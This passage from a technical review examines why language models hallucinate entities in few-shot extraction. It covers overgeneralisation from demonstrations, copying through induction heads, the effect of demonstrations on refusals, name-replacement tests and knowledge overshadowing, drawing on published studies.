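Si and colleagues studied ambiguity directly, in text classification rather than extraction. They gave GPT-3 models demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. The researchers then tested the models on texts where the two features pointed to different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

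Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label, and no instruction. For each pair of features, the researchers drew three sets of demonstrations and averaged the results on 1,200 test texts. They scored each feature *h* by the share of test texts for which the model's label *f(x)* matched the label that the feature predicts:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

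A score of 50% means the model favoured neither feature. text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, almost always classified reviews by sentiment. When the competing feature was the final punctuation mark, it classified 99.1% of the test texts by sentiment. On toxic and non-toxic comments, it showed no clear preference between toxicity and features such as the gender or religion mentioned.

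Training made a large difference on some tasks. In one, the models saw ambiguous demonstrations and had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The original GPT-3 instead labelled the sentence pairs by genre, such as government documents or fiction, 88.5% of the time, while text-davinci-002 did so 34.1% of the time.

Si and colleagues also tested whether more varied demonstrations could change the rule. They kept the number at 16 but replaced half with examples that fit the competing feature and contradicted sentiment. In a separate condition, they kept the ambiguous examples and added a sentence to each one explaining the label. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the competing feature:

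| Feature competing with sentiment | Ambiguous examples | Half contradict sentiment | Ambiguous, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6% | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Contains a word such as "food" | 2.2% | 34.3% | 32.6% |
| Length of review | 1.4% | 23.9% | 57.4% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 2.0% | 49.5% |

Varied examples changed the rule almost completely for film and restaurant reviews, as the Bayesian illustration would predict. For punctuation, however, the model kept following the sentiment rule after eight examples contradicted it, which the illustration would not predict. A Bayesian explanation would need a tiny starting probability for the punctuation rule and a high tolerance for exceptions to the sentiment rule. Si and colleagues suggest instead that models may partly recognise tasks they already know and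 fail to use some of the information in the demonstrations.

In extraction, models may rarely adopt the rule "fill every type", because it concerns form rather than meaning, like the rule about punctuation. But training data contains many completed forms and database records, which could make full outputs familiar and the rule more like the one about the subject of a review. The experiment can't settle this, because a model that chooses between two labels has no opportunity to invent a name.

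It also used 16 demonstrations, and a single demonstration is consistent with more rules. The outcome should therefore depend even more on the biases a model has before it processes the prompt. If these biases favour the right rule, a single demonstration would cause few errors even though it is ambiguous.

An instruction can help more than varied examples. In the test on pairs of sentences, one competing feature was whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "not". Text-davinci-002 followed this feature 34.7% of the time with ambiguous examples and 35.4% when half the examples were unambiguous. When an instruction named the feature, this rose to 63.4%. Instructions helped the original GPT-3 much less, so a result for one kind of model may not apply to another.

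### Labelling words that are not entities

If a model has learned that every input yields an entity, it should make the most mistakes on inputs that contain none. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) report a strong tendency of this kind in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, although they tested single words and phrases rather than whole sentences.

In one system, a small trained model first examined candidate phrases in a sentence. A large language model then received a multiple-choice question about a candidate, with "does not belong to any known entities" as one option. This second step improved accuracy on candidates that were difficult for the small model and reduced it on the easy ones.

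Most of the easy candidates were not entities. In FewNERD, a dataset with 66 entity types, non-entities outnumbered entities by 9.4 to 1 among the easy candidates but only 1.3 to 1 among the difficult ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that the large models did badly on easy candidates because they labelled so many non-entities as entities.

Ma and colleagues describe mistakes that they call hallucinations. In a sentence about a Roman soldier who "died 5th century AD", the model labelled "died" as a person. In another, it labelled the word "of" as an organisation. They attribute other mistakes to entity boundaries, as when the model labelled "Baron" as a person although the entity was the full name "Baron Carl Hurleman".

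All of these words are in the input, so none is a fabricated entity. The multiple-choice format made fabrication nearly impossible, because the question supplied the phrase. The errors show a tendency to assign a type where none applies. If a prompt asks a model to list entities freely, the same tendency might lead it to invent a name.

The demonstrations are an unlikely cause of these errors. Each prompt had four, and the FewNERD set included two in which the correct answer was that the phrase was not an entity: "392", from a legal citation, and "St.", from "Mount St. Helens". A model would have had to ignore half of these examples to learn from them that every phrase is an entity.

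Another experiment by Ma and colleagues gives weak evidence that uneven demonstrations can do harm. They added explanations to the demonstrations for CODEX, an OpenAI model, but only where the sentence contained an entity, and F1 on FewNERD fell from 54.0 to 36.6. One possible reason is the visible difference between sentences with and without entities. Ma and colleagues also suggest that some explanations were poor and that the extra text left room for fewer demonstrations.

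### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid inventing something by declining to answer. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, compared how often models declined with and without demonstrations. They asked four models about US court cases without giving them any text to consult.

In one task, the models had to supply a word-for-word quotation from a judge's opinion. In another, they had to supply a case's citation, the reference that tells lawyers where to find it. The prompts had either no demonstrations or three, and every demonstration for these two tasks contained a full answer. The table shows how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 declined:

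| Task and court | GPT-4, none | GPT-4, three | GPT-3.5, none | GPT-3.5, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Supreme Court | 68.6% | 14.6% | 77.1% | 0.0% |
| Quotation, appeals courts | 99.9% | 36.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Quotation, district courts | 99.9% | 25.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Citation, Supreme Court | 9.5% | 17.5% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Citation, appeals courts | 25.3% | 52.7% | 19.5% | 0.6% |
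| Citation, district courts | 38.6% | 72.9% | 29.5% | 5.4% |

GPT-3.5's behaviour was largely consistent with overgeneralisation. After three demonstrations with full answers, it never declined to give a quotation and rarely declined to give a citation. GPT-4 also declined to give quotations far less often, but it declined to give citations about twice as often as before. If it had learned from the demonstrations that every question gets an answer, it should have declined less often on both tasks.

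The other two models, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, seldom refused to answer, with or without demonstrations, so a demonstration could do little to reduce their refusals. Llama 2's highest refusal rate on these tasks was 7.6%, for quotations from Supreme Court cases without demonstrations.

Dahl and colleagues attribute the effect to commercial training. Developers train many models to be reluctant to answer, and demonstrations overcome this reluctance. On this explanation, the examples make it clear that the user wants an answer, but they don't lead the model to a false conclusion about court cases. Reluctance to give quotations may also have little to do with knowledge, since a model can decline for other reasons, such as safety concerns.

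Dahl and colleagues counted refusals as non-hallucinations, and overall hallucination rates were lower without demonstrations, largely because the models declined to answer more often. Demonstrations could plausibly increase the number of invented answers by making models less likely to decline. Similarly, one demonstration made LLaMA 2 return far more diseases, both right and wrong.

Extraction differs because an empty field is the correct answer when a text names nothing of that type, rather than an admission of ignorance. The study also had no prompts for these tasks in which a demonstration declined to answer, so it could not test whether varied demonstrations would have preserved the refusals.

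### Comparing full and partly empty demonstrations

A more direct test would use the same input texts throughout and vary only whether the single demonstration's output is full or partly empty. The inputs would be sentences that mention no people, organisations or places, such as "The meeting ended early because of the rain". Any name in the output would then be fabricated, so researchers would not need to argue about the gold annotation.

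It would be a mistake to keep the sentence about Maria Lopez and delete "Acme" from its output. The demonstration would then be wrong, and it might teach the model to omit organisations. The sentence has to change along with the output:

| Condition | Sentence in the demonstration | Output in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Maria Lopez joined Acme in Lisbon | Person: Maria Lopez. Organisation: Acme. Place: Lisbon |
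| Partly empty | Maria Lopez met Ana Reyes and Tom Beck | Person: Maria Lopez, Ana Reyes, Tom Beck. Organisation: none. Place: none |

Both demonstrations list three names, so the rule "give three items" could not explain a difference in results between them. The model also has the same number of names to copy in both conditions. But only the full demonstration includes an organisation and a place, which may be easier to copy into the matching fields. Researchers should therefore count copied entities separately and check whether a difference remains when they are excluded.

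The partly empty demonstration also shows the model how to write an empty field. The model might then fabricate less simply because it has seen "none" given as an answer. To remove this advantage, both conditions should include an instruction to write "none" when a type is missing. The scoring program must then ignore "none", as it should any other placeholder.

Let *F* be the share of inputs for which the model returns at least one fabricated entity. The effect of the demonstration is the difference between the two conditions:

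$$\Delta = F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{partly empty}}$$

Each of the three candidate causes would produce a different result. If the model only recalls names from training, the rate should be about the same in both conditions, because the inputs are the same. If it only copies, any difference should disappear once researchers exclude copied entities. If it overgeneralises, *Δ* should stay above zero even after copied entities are excluded.

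Identifying where the names came from would require a separate analysis even after a positive result, because a model that overgeneralises still has to copy or recall them.

Like any one-shot test, this one needs repeating with many demonstrations, in this case pairs on different subjects. Researchers should also include texts that name organisations and places. If the partly empty demonstration makes the model miss these names, it has reduced fabrication by making the model return fewer entities overall.

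The test may need many inputs if fabrication is rare. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent inputs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same inputs in both conditions usually reduces this number. Short texts without names are easy to generate, so the sample size is not a serious obstacle.

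### Over-labelling without a demonstration

One objection to this test is that models label things that are not entities even when the prompt has no demonstration. Ma and colleagues' results support this objection. They removed the demonstrations from GPT-4's prompts and let it choose from all the entity types. On FewNERD, the combined system still had an F1 of 62.4 when GPT-4 reviewed only the difficult candidates, but F1 fell to 12.5 when it reviewed every candidate. F1 does not separate false positives from other errors, but false positives are the most likely explanation for the drop because most of the added candidates were non-entities.

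A defender of the test can reply that only the difference between conditions matters. Any tendency to fabricate that a model has without a demonstration is present in both conditions, so it cancels out. If fabrications are more common after the full demonstration, something about the demonstrations must be causing the increase.

The reply is right about that, but the difference alone does not show that the full demonstration does any harm. Consider three invented sets of results, with the share of inputs that produce a fabricated entity:

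| Result | No demonstration | Partly empty | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 6% | 15% |
| B | 15% | 6% | 15% |
| C | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Results A and B both give a difference of nine percentage points. In A, the full demonstration adds fabrications, as expected under the overgeneralisation hypothesis. In B, it adds none, and the partly empty demonstration removes some that the model would have produced without a demonstration. The model in B may still be following the rule "fill every type", but if so, it must have learned the rule from the instruction or its training. In C, the demonstrations make no difference.

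Adding a condition without a demonstration would distinguish A from B, but removing the demonstration also removes information about the format and the task. To reduce this problem, every condition could include a detailed instruction that specifies the output format and defines each type. Researchers could also test a demonstration from an unrelated task, such as translation, to check whether any example at all makes the model more likely to answer.

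The size of the difference matters as well. If a model fabricated names for 30% of empty inputs without a demonstration and 32% with a full one, overgeneralisation from the demonstration could be real and still account for very few of the errors. Changing the demonstration would then do little to help users.

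## How names are copied out of the demonstration

Models sometimes return a name from the demonstration that the new text never mentions. The documentation for *LangExtract*, Google's library for extracting information with language models, warns that models "may occasionally extract content from few-shot examples rather than the input text". It gives no rate, but the problem is familiar enough that the software flags any extraction it can't find in the input.

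The documentation's example could hide this error. Its single demonstration, which also appears in Google's *Introducing LangExtract*, is the line in which Romeo compares Juliet to the sun. The new input is a sentence about Juliet longing for Romeo. If a model copied "Romeo" from the demonstration, the output would look correct because the name is also in the input.

### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, study a type of head that repeats earlier sequences. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next:

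$$[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

In the running example, the demonstration's output contains "organisation Acme". Suppose the model has just written "person Chen, organisation" for the new sentence. If each word is one token, copying would work like this:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it. The activations at "Acme" therefore include the information that "organisation" came just before.
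2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for a token that came after an earlier "organisation", and finds "Acme".
3. The induction head attends to "Acme" and raises its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

Raising a token's logit by *δ* multiplies its odds by *e<sup>δ</sup>*. If *δ* is 3, the odds rise about twentyfold, which would raise a probability of 1% to 17%, but one of 0.01% to only 0.2%. Copying should therefore be most common when the model has no strong alternative, such as a real organisation in the text or a clear instruction to write "none".

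Induction alone would often give the wrong answer in extraction. After "person", for example, it makes "Maria" more likely, because "Maria" followed "person" in the demonstration. The model can return "Chen" only if other components outweigh this effect. If the model starts copying the name and outputs "Maria", induction then makes "Lopez" likely, because "Lopez" followed "Maria" both times in the demonstration.

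Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed at the same time as a sharp improvement in in-context learning, and removing them from small models made in-context learning much worse. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones, which is a much broader ability than following a demonstration.

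Learning to copy helps a model predict its training text. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus had already appeared within the preceding context of up to 4,000 tokens. Many of these must be common words such as "the", which a model could predict without copying, but names also tend to recur within a document.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads also complete patterns approximately, so a token that is only similar to an earlier one can trigger the same continuation. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a related effect in classification, where the model tends to copy a demonstration's label, correct or not, when the demonstration's text closely resembles the test input. This might help explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse in Chen and colleagues' tests when the demonstration was the training example most similar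 to the input.

### Heads that copy whole names

Many names span several tokens, and a model does not have to copy them one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or names. They call these "concept induction heads" and call the original type "token induction heads".

To find attention heads that copy whole names, Feucht and colleagues gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a random sequence that ended in a name, followed by the same sequence without the name. They then transferred the output of one head at a time into a run where the first half of the prompt had different tokens. If the head raised the probability of the name's second token before the model had written the first, it was probably carrying the whole name. These heads attended mainly to the last token of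 a name, whereas token induction heads attended to the next token to copy.

The researchers then disabled each type of head. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the strongest concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on word-for-word copying. Disabling the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still copy English words. When asked to repeat a sentence, it often paraphrased instead.

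A model might therefore copy a name from the demonstration in a different form, such as "Lisboa" for "Lisbon", which a plain text search of the demonstration would miss. The results also suggest that disabling token induction heads would not stop a model from copying familiar names, because the concept heads could still copy them.

### Copying errors in small models

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, define a copying error as a wrong answer that is also one of the demonstrations' answers. If the correct answer is *y*, the model's answer is *ŷ* and the *n* demonstrations have answers *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>n</sub>*, a copying error is any answer for which:

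$$\hat{y} \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y} \in \{y_1, \ldots, y_n\}$$

The main example is counting vowels. The prompt pairs "New York" with 2 and "Lyon" with 1, then gives "Florida", for which the right answer is 3. Answering 1 or 2 counts as a copying error because those numbers appear in the prompt's examples, while any other wrong answer, such as 5, is an ordinary mistake.

The definition can overstate copying when there are few possible answers. Most words have only a few vowels, so a model that miscounts them will often give a number that is also in the prompt. With more demonstrations, a larger share of wrong answers will match one by chance. Names are far more varied, so a match is stronger evidence of copying.

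Ali and colleagues reported that most of the errors made by GPT-2 Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B were copying errors. The models were asked to change letters to lower case, form plurals and turn verbs into their "-ing" form. All three models are old and small, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models copy.

The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible, using vowel-counting prompts on which the model made a copying error. For each prompt, they calculated the gap *ΔL* between the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of the demonstrations' answers. A method called integrated gradients estimates how much each neuron contributes to this gap. It increases the neuron's value from zero to its normal value *ŵ* in 20 steps and adds up the effects:

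$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\hat{w}}{20}\sum_{r=1}^{20} \left.\frac{\partial\,|\Delta L|}{\partial w}\right|_{w\,=\,\frac{r}{20}\hat{w}}$$

After averaging the scores over the prompts, Ali and colleagues pruned the highest-scoring neurons by setting their weights to zero. They tried removing 1% to 10% of the neurons in each layer and kept whichever setting worked best on a separate set of vowel-counting examples. They then tested the pruned models on other tasks. The table shows accuracy before and after pruning:

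| Model and task | One demonstration | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, upper case | 24% → 53% | 96% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| OPT-350M, upper case | 24% → 51% | 72% → 87% | 85% → 94% | 92% → 97% |
| OPT-1.3B, lower case | 1% → 13% | 24% → 83% | 76% → 98% | 94% → 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, "-ing" form | 10% → 30% | 29% → 49% | 35% → 52% | 43% → 57% |
| GPT-2 Small, capital of a country | 11% → 11% | 22% → 22% | 24% → 24% | 25% → 25% |

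The models did worst with one demonstration, and pruning often helped a great deal. The gains appear to depend on which neurons are removed. Pruning the same share at random raised GPT-2 Small's one-shot accuracy on upper case only to 34%, and slightly lowered OPT-350M's. Pruning did not help GPT-2 Small with capital cities, perhaps because it did not know the answers.

These figures are accuracy scores, not copying rates, so they do not show how much of the improvement from extra demonstrations comes from less copying.

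Pruning could also be risky in extraction. The researchers chose neurons using prompts where the correct answer was not among the demonstrations' answers, so copying one of those answers was always wrong. In extraction, the model has to copy the correct names from the input. If the same neurons help with both kinds of copying, pruning them could remove "Chen" along with "Acme".

### Copying in newer models

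In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models with up to 13 billion parameters on a task with made-up words, where copying and following the rule lead to different answers. They found that larger and newer models vary widely in how much they copy.

Each prompt defines four endings. In one prompt, "-or" means big, "-il" means small, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um" and then asks for "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies "-um" from the closest example would answer "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every prompt, so a model cannot recall the answer from training.

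If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability of the copied answer and *p*<sub>r</sub> that of the correct one, the preference for copying is:

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}$$

Six of the models scored at least 0.70, eight scored 0.30 or less, and three were in between. This measure ignores all other answers, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that a model copies 91% of the time. The table also shows what some of the models wrote when they could answer freely:

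| Model | P(copy) | Wrote the copied answer | Wrote the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 13% | 1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 47% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 3% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 4% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 1% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0% | 93% |

Many of the remaining answers had only one of the two endings. Model size alone does not explain the differences, since Pythia 12B usually preferred the copied answer and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B did not.

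Training seems to matter more. Yang and colleagues examined versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of training. Early on, the model's choice between the two answers depended mainly on the ending in the closest example. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, it began to depend more on the word in the question, such as "many". But its accuracy in choosing among four possible answers did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. Pythia 6.9B was trained on only about 0.3 trillion tokens in total.

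The type of training data can also greatly affect copying. When Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B and replaced 3% of the data with documents that define endings and then ask about them, P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero within 50 million tokens.

In one experiment on suppressing copying, the researchers trained a smaller SmolLM2 model with a penalty that almost stopped ten copy-favouring attention heads from attending to the end of the closest example. The model still never wrote the correct answer. Similarly, a model prevented from copying "Acme" might write "Geneva Holdings" instead if it still predicts an organisation's name.

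These results suggest that better-trained models copy less, but they do not show how often models copy names in extraction. The task tested here requires combining two endings into a new word, whereas extraction only requires finding the right name or leaving the field empty. The models tested are also much weaker than the best current ones.

### Copying is not overgeneralisation

Overgeneralisation means applying a regularity to inputs where it does not hold, though people sometimes use the word for any error in which a model follows its demonstration too closely. A model that copies "Acme" has failed to generalise, because it has reproduced one detail of the demonstration instead of finding the regularity that connects the sentence to its output. Ali and colleagues also describe copying as an alternative to learning the underlying pattern.

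One could object that copying is just overgeneralisation with a very specific rule, such as "the organisation is always Acme". That rule fits the demonstration perfectly but does not hold for the sentence about Chen, so a model that applied it there would be overgeneralising.

The objection is sound, but accepting it would make the term "overgeneralisation" less useful. It would cover almost any output taken from a demonstration, including errors with different remedies. Using a placeholder name in the demonstration might make copied names easy to filter out, but it would not address the cause if the model has learned to fill every entity type. The terms are more useful if "overgeneralisation" refers only to the pattern of the output and "copying" only to the names in it.

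The distinction between overgeneralising a rule and copying a name is about behaviour, and the same mechanism could produce both. In the demonstration, a comma comes before "organisation", so an induction head could make "organisation" more likely after "person Chen," in the new output. It could then make "Acme" more likely after "organisation". The first step would look like following the rule "fill every type", and the second would look like copying. Finding that a model uses induction heads therefore does not show which kind of error it has made.

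### The name-replacement test

Researchers can test for copying by replacing the names in the demonstration and checking whether the hallucinated names change to match. For example, they could replace "Acme" with an invented name, "Quorvane", in both the demonstration's sentence and its output, then rerun the same inputs without changing anything else in the prompt.

Suppose none of the inputs names an organisation, and the model gives these answers:

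| Organisation in the output | Demonstration with "Acme" | Demonstration with "Quorvane" |
|---|---|---|
| Acme | 8% | 3% |
| Quorvane | 0% | 5% |
| Another name | 4% | 4% |
| None | 88% | 88% |

In these invented results, the model returns "Acme" for 3% of inputs even when the name is not in the prompt, so it must have a different source for those. The effect of showing "Acme" is the difference:

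$$P(\text{Acme} \mid \text{Acme shown}) - P(\text{Acme} \mid \text{Quorvane shown}) = 8\% - 3\% = 5\%$$

The replacement test shows that about five of the eight percentage points depend on the name being in the demonstration. Searching the demonstration for each output name would label the full 8% as copied entities.

The test shows where a name came from, but not why the model named an organisation at all. The total share of fabricated organisations is 12% with either demonstration. This could happen if the model had learned to fill every entity type, or if both names were easy to copy. Comparing full and partly empty demonstrations would help separate these explanations.

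*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) defines a similar measure, the copy rate, for models that process images as well as text. It is the share of answers that match the label of the most recent demonstration. This includes correct answers, so a high rate may be harmless. The paper therefore also includes tests with shuffled or arbitrary labels, to check whether the model uses what the demonstrations show. Extraction tests can avoid the problem by using inputs that do not contain the demonstration's names, so that any match is an error.

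### What happens when researchers swap names

Replacing a name only in the demonstration's output would spoil the test, because the output would no longer fit the sentence. Mamooler, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *PICLe*, show how much this matters. They gave models ten demonstrations for finding chemicals, genes or diseases in biomedical sentences, and changed the names in different ways. In one sentence, for example, they replaced the chemical "GABA" with the random word "unmeliorated". The table shows how Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, performed on average across five datasets:

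| Names replaced in the demonstrations | F1 compared with no demonstrations |
|---|---|
| None | Higher |
| In the answers only | Lower |
| In the sentences only | Higher |
| In both, to match | Higher |

Replacing the names in both places reduced F1 only slightly compared with correct demonstrations, so the name-replacement test should not make the task much harder. In the third row, the demonstrations listed real chemicals that were no longer in their sentences, which could have taught the model to fabricate names. More surprisingly, F1 stayed above the zero-shot level. Mamooler and colleagues think the model could still infer from the rest of the sentence that it had contained an entity.

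They did not count how often the random words appeared in the model's answers. Words such as "unmeliorated" would have been ideal for this, since a model would almost never produce them by chance in a list of chemicals.

Changing the names in a prompt can affect a model's answer even when the model does not copy them. Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, replaced first names in prompts for two older models, Flan-T5-XL and GPT-J. In one prompt, a demonstration about sharing lollipops featured a boy named Jason, and a model answered a question about loaves of bread incorrectly. When the researchers changed the male names in the demonstrations to Douglas, the model answered correctly, although neither name was relevant to the question.

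Replacing names changed accuracy on their reasoning tasks by between −2.7 and +8.0 percentage points. The researchers could not explain the differences by how common the names were, how many tokens they had or how predictable they made the prompt. The replacement test therefore proves copying only if the new hallucinated names match the replacements, not if they merely change, and researchers should repeat it with several sets of names.

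Some changes will be hard to classify. If a model returned "Portugal" after a demonstration containing "Lisbon", and "Finland" after the researchers changed the city to Tampere, the demonstration would have influenced the answer. But neither country's name was copied from it, so such cases need a separate count.

An invented replacement name such as "Quorvane" is unlikely to match by chance, but models may copy it less readily than a familiar one. Feucht and colleagues found that individual attention heads were much better at copying whole names than random sequences of tokens. Testing both invented names and real but uncommon ones would show whether the kind of name affects the result.

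Names can also influence which relationships a model extracts. *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (2024) reports that models became more robust to name changes when each demonstration came with a second version that differed only in its names. The prompt also told the models to rely on the context rather than the names, so the extra versions may not be the only cause of the improvement.

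A model with a separate copying component could provide more direct evidence. Godey and Artzi built models with up to 1.7 billion parameters that combine two predictions for each token *v*, one from the usual output layer and one that can only choose tokens already in the context:

$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The weight *λ* measures how much the model relies on the copying component, which assigns a probability to each earlier position. If such a model returned "Acme", researchers could check whether this component had assigned a high probability to the name's position in the demonstration. A low *λ* would not rule out copying, because induction heads in the rest of the model can also copy.

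## Entities supplied from the model's training

Some hallucinated names appear in neither the input nor the demonstration, so the model can't have copied them from the prompt. Suppose the input is "Microsoft reported higher profits on Tuesday" and the model lists Bill Gates as a person. Training text about Microsoft often mentions Gates, its co-founder, so his name is a likely continuation once the model starts writing a person's name. A model can make this mistake without any demonstration.

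Values can come from training in the same way. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) describes a small model that extracted data from papers on materials. It sometimes returned 3.64 ångströms, the well-known lattice spacing of penta-graphene, for papers about other materials. Checking each value against its source paper caught these errors.

One way to look for recall is to compare how probable a name is with and without the source text. Cao and colleagues did this for their news summaries. If *e* is a name, *c* the rest of the summary and *S* the source, the two probabilities are:

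$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = p(e \mid c) \qquad p_{\text{posterior}}(e) = p(e \mid c, S)$$

A high prior means that a model could have supplied the name without the source. Cao and colleagues gave a classifier both probabilities and whether the name occurs in the source. The classifier identified hallucinated names with 93.1% accuracy, barely better than the 92.9% for a text search alone. But it was much better than the search at separating true names from false ones, with 91.0% accuracy against 81.3%. The probabilities are therefore more useful for explaining a hallucinated name than for finding it.

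### Knowledge overshadowing

Training can also make a model ignore part of a question. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo, whose training data is public, to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its answers included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones.

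They call this knowledge overshadowing. A common condition *A* overshadows a rarer condition *B* when removing *B* from the prompt would hardly change the output *y*:

$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

To test whether imbalanced training data causes the effect, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on questions and answers about invented facts. In each set, one kind of fact outnumbered another by between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. Both kinds of question shared some wording, *A*. The common questions also contained *B* and had the answer *C*, while the rare ones contained *D* and had a different answer. The relative hallucination rate compares how often the model gave the common answer to each kind of question:

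$$\text{rHR} = \frac{\hat{p}(C \mid A, D)}{\hat{p}(C \mid A, B)}$$

The ratio is the error rate on rare questions divided by the share of common questions answered correctly. The division keeps a model that learned very little from appearing reliable.

| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, time of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, place of an event | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
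| Llama-2-7B, questions with "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Pythia-410M, place of an event | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The rate rose with the imbalance in every case, even though the training sets contained the correct answers to the rare questions. It also rose when the shared wording was longer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to the error, but the evidence is weaker. The comparison on ordinary language mixes model families. Within the Pythia family, the average rate on random tokens was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for the largest, with almost no change across the three sizes in between.

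### Overgeneralisation during training

Zhang and colleagues interpret overshadowing as overgeneralisation of the common pattern. To test this, they measured generalisation with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. A gradient tells the training program which way to adjust a weight to reduce the error on an example. If *g* is the gradient for one weight across the training examples, the ratio is:

$$\text{GSNR} = \frac{(\text{mean of } g)^2}{\text{variance of } g}$$

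A high ratio means the examples push the weight in the same direction, so what the model learns from some of them is likely to hold for others. When the researchers varied the imbalance and the length of the shared wording, the hallucination rate rose with this ratio.

That correlation could arise simply because imbalance increases both. The researchers also varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and usually improves generalisation. Stronger weight decay raised both the ratio and the hallucination rate. This is better evidence of a link because it does not depend on changing the balance of the examples.

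They also derived an upper bound on the model's error for the common pattern. In simplified form, with *M* examples of that pattern, the bound holds with probability 1 − *δ*:

$$\text{error on new cases} \lesssim \text{training error} + 2\mu\,\mathfrak{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2M}}$$

Here 𝔑 measures how flexible the model is, and *μ* gets smaller as the shared wording gets longer. If *δ* is 0.05, raising *M* from 100 to 1,000 reduces the last term from 0.12 to 0.04. More examples and longer shared wording therefore guarantee better generalisation of the common pattern, and both increased hallucination in the experiments. But the bound does not cover errors on the rare pattern, so it does not prove that better generalisation causes them.

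In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found that the relative hallucination rate *R* follows a logarithmic relation:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c} \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c} \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

*P* is the ratio of common to rare examples, *L* is the length of the whole query divided by the length of its distinguishing part, and *S* is model size. The other symbols are fitted constants. Each doubling of *P* should therefore add the same amount to the rate. The earlier results for Llama-2-7B on places roughly fit this. The rate rose by 8.4 points from 25:1 to 50:1 and by 6.6 points from 50:1 to 100:1. The relation can't continue indefinitely, since the rate on random tokens had already reached 100%.

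The researchers used the relation to predict hallucination rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8.0%. For a true rate of 50%, that would be an error of four percentage points.

The length effect also appeared in GPT-4o. When a short question put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. When the question described the box at length, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment with a living cat. This is only one example, but it suggests that a long, familiar context can outweigh one important word.

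Overshadowing shows that models can overgeneralise, but they do so during training, from many examples that change their weights. Under the one-shot hypothesis, the model infers a rule from one demonstration while its weights stay the same. None of these experiments varied a demonstration, so they do not show that a demonstration has the same effect. In overshadowing, the model also makes a different kind of error. It replaces a correct answer with a more common one, whereas a model that invents an organisation for the sentence about Chen fills a field that should be empty.

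### Medical codes that do not exist

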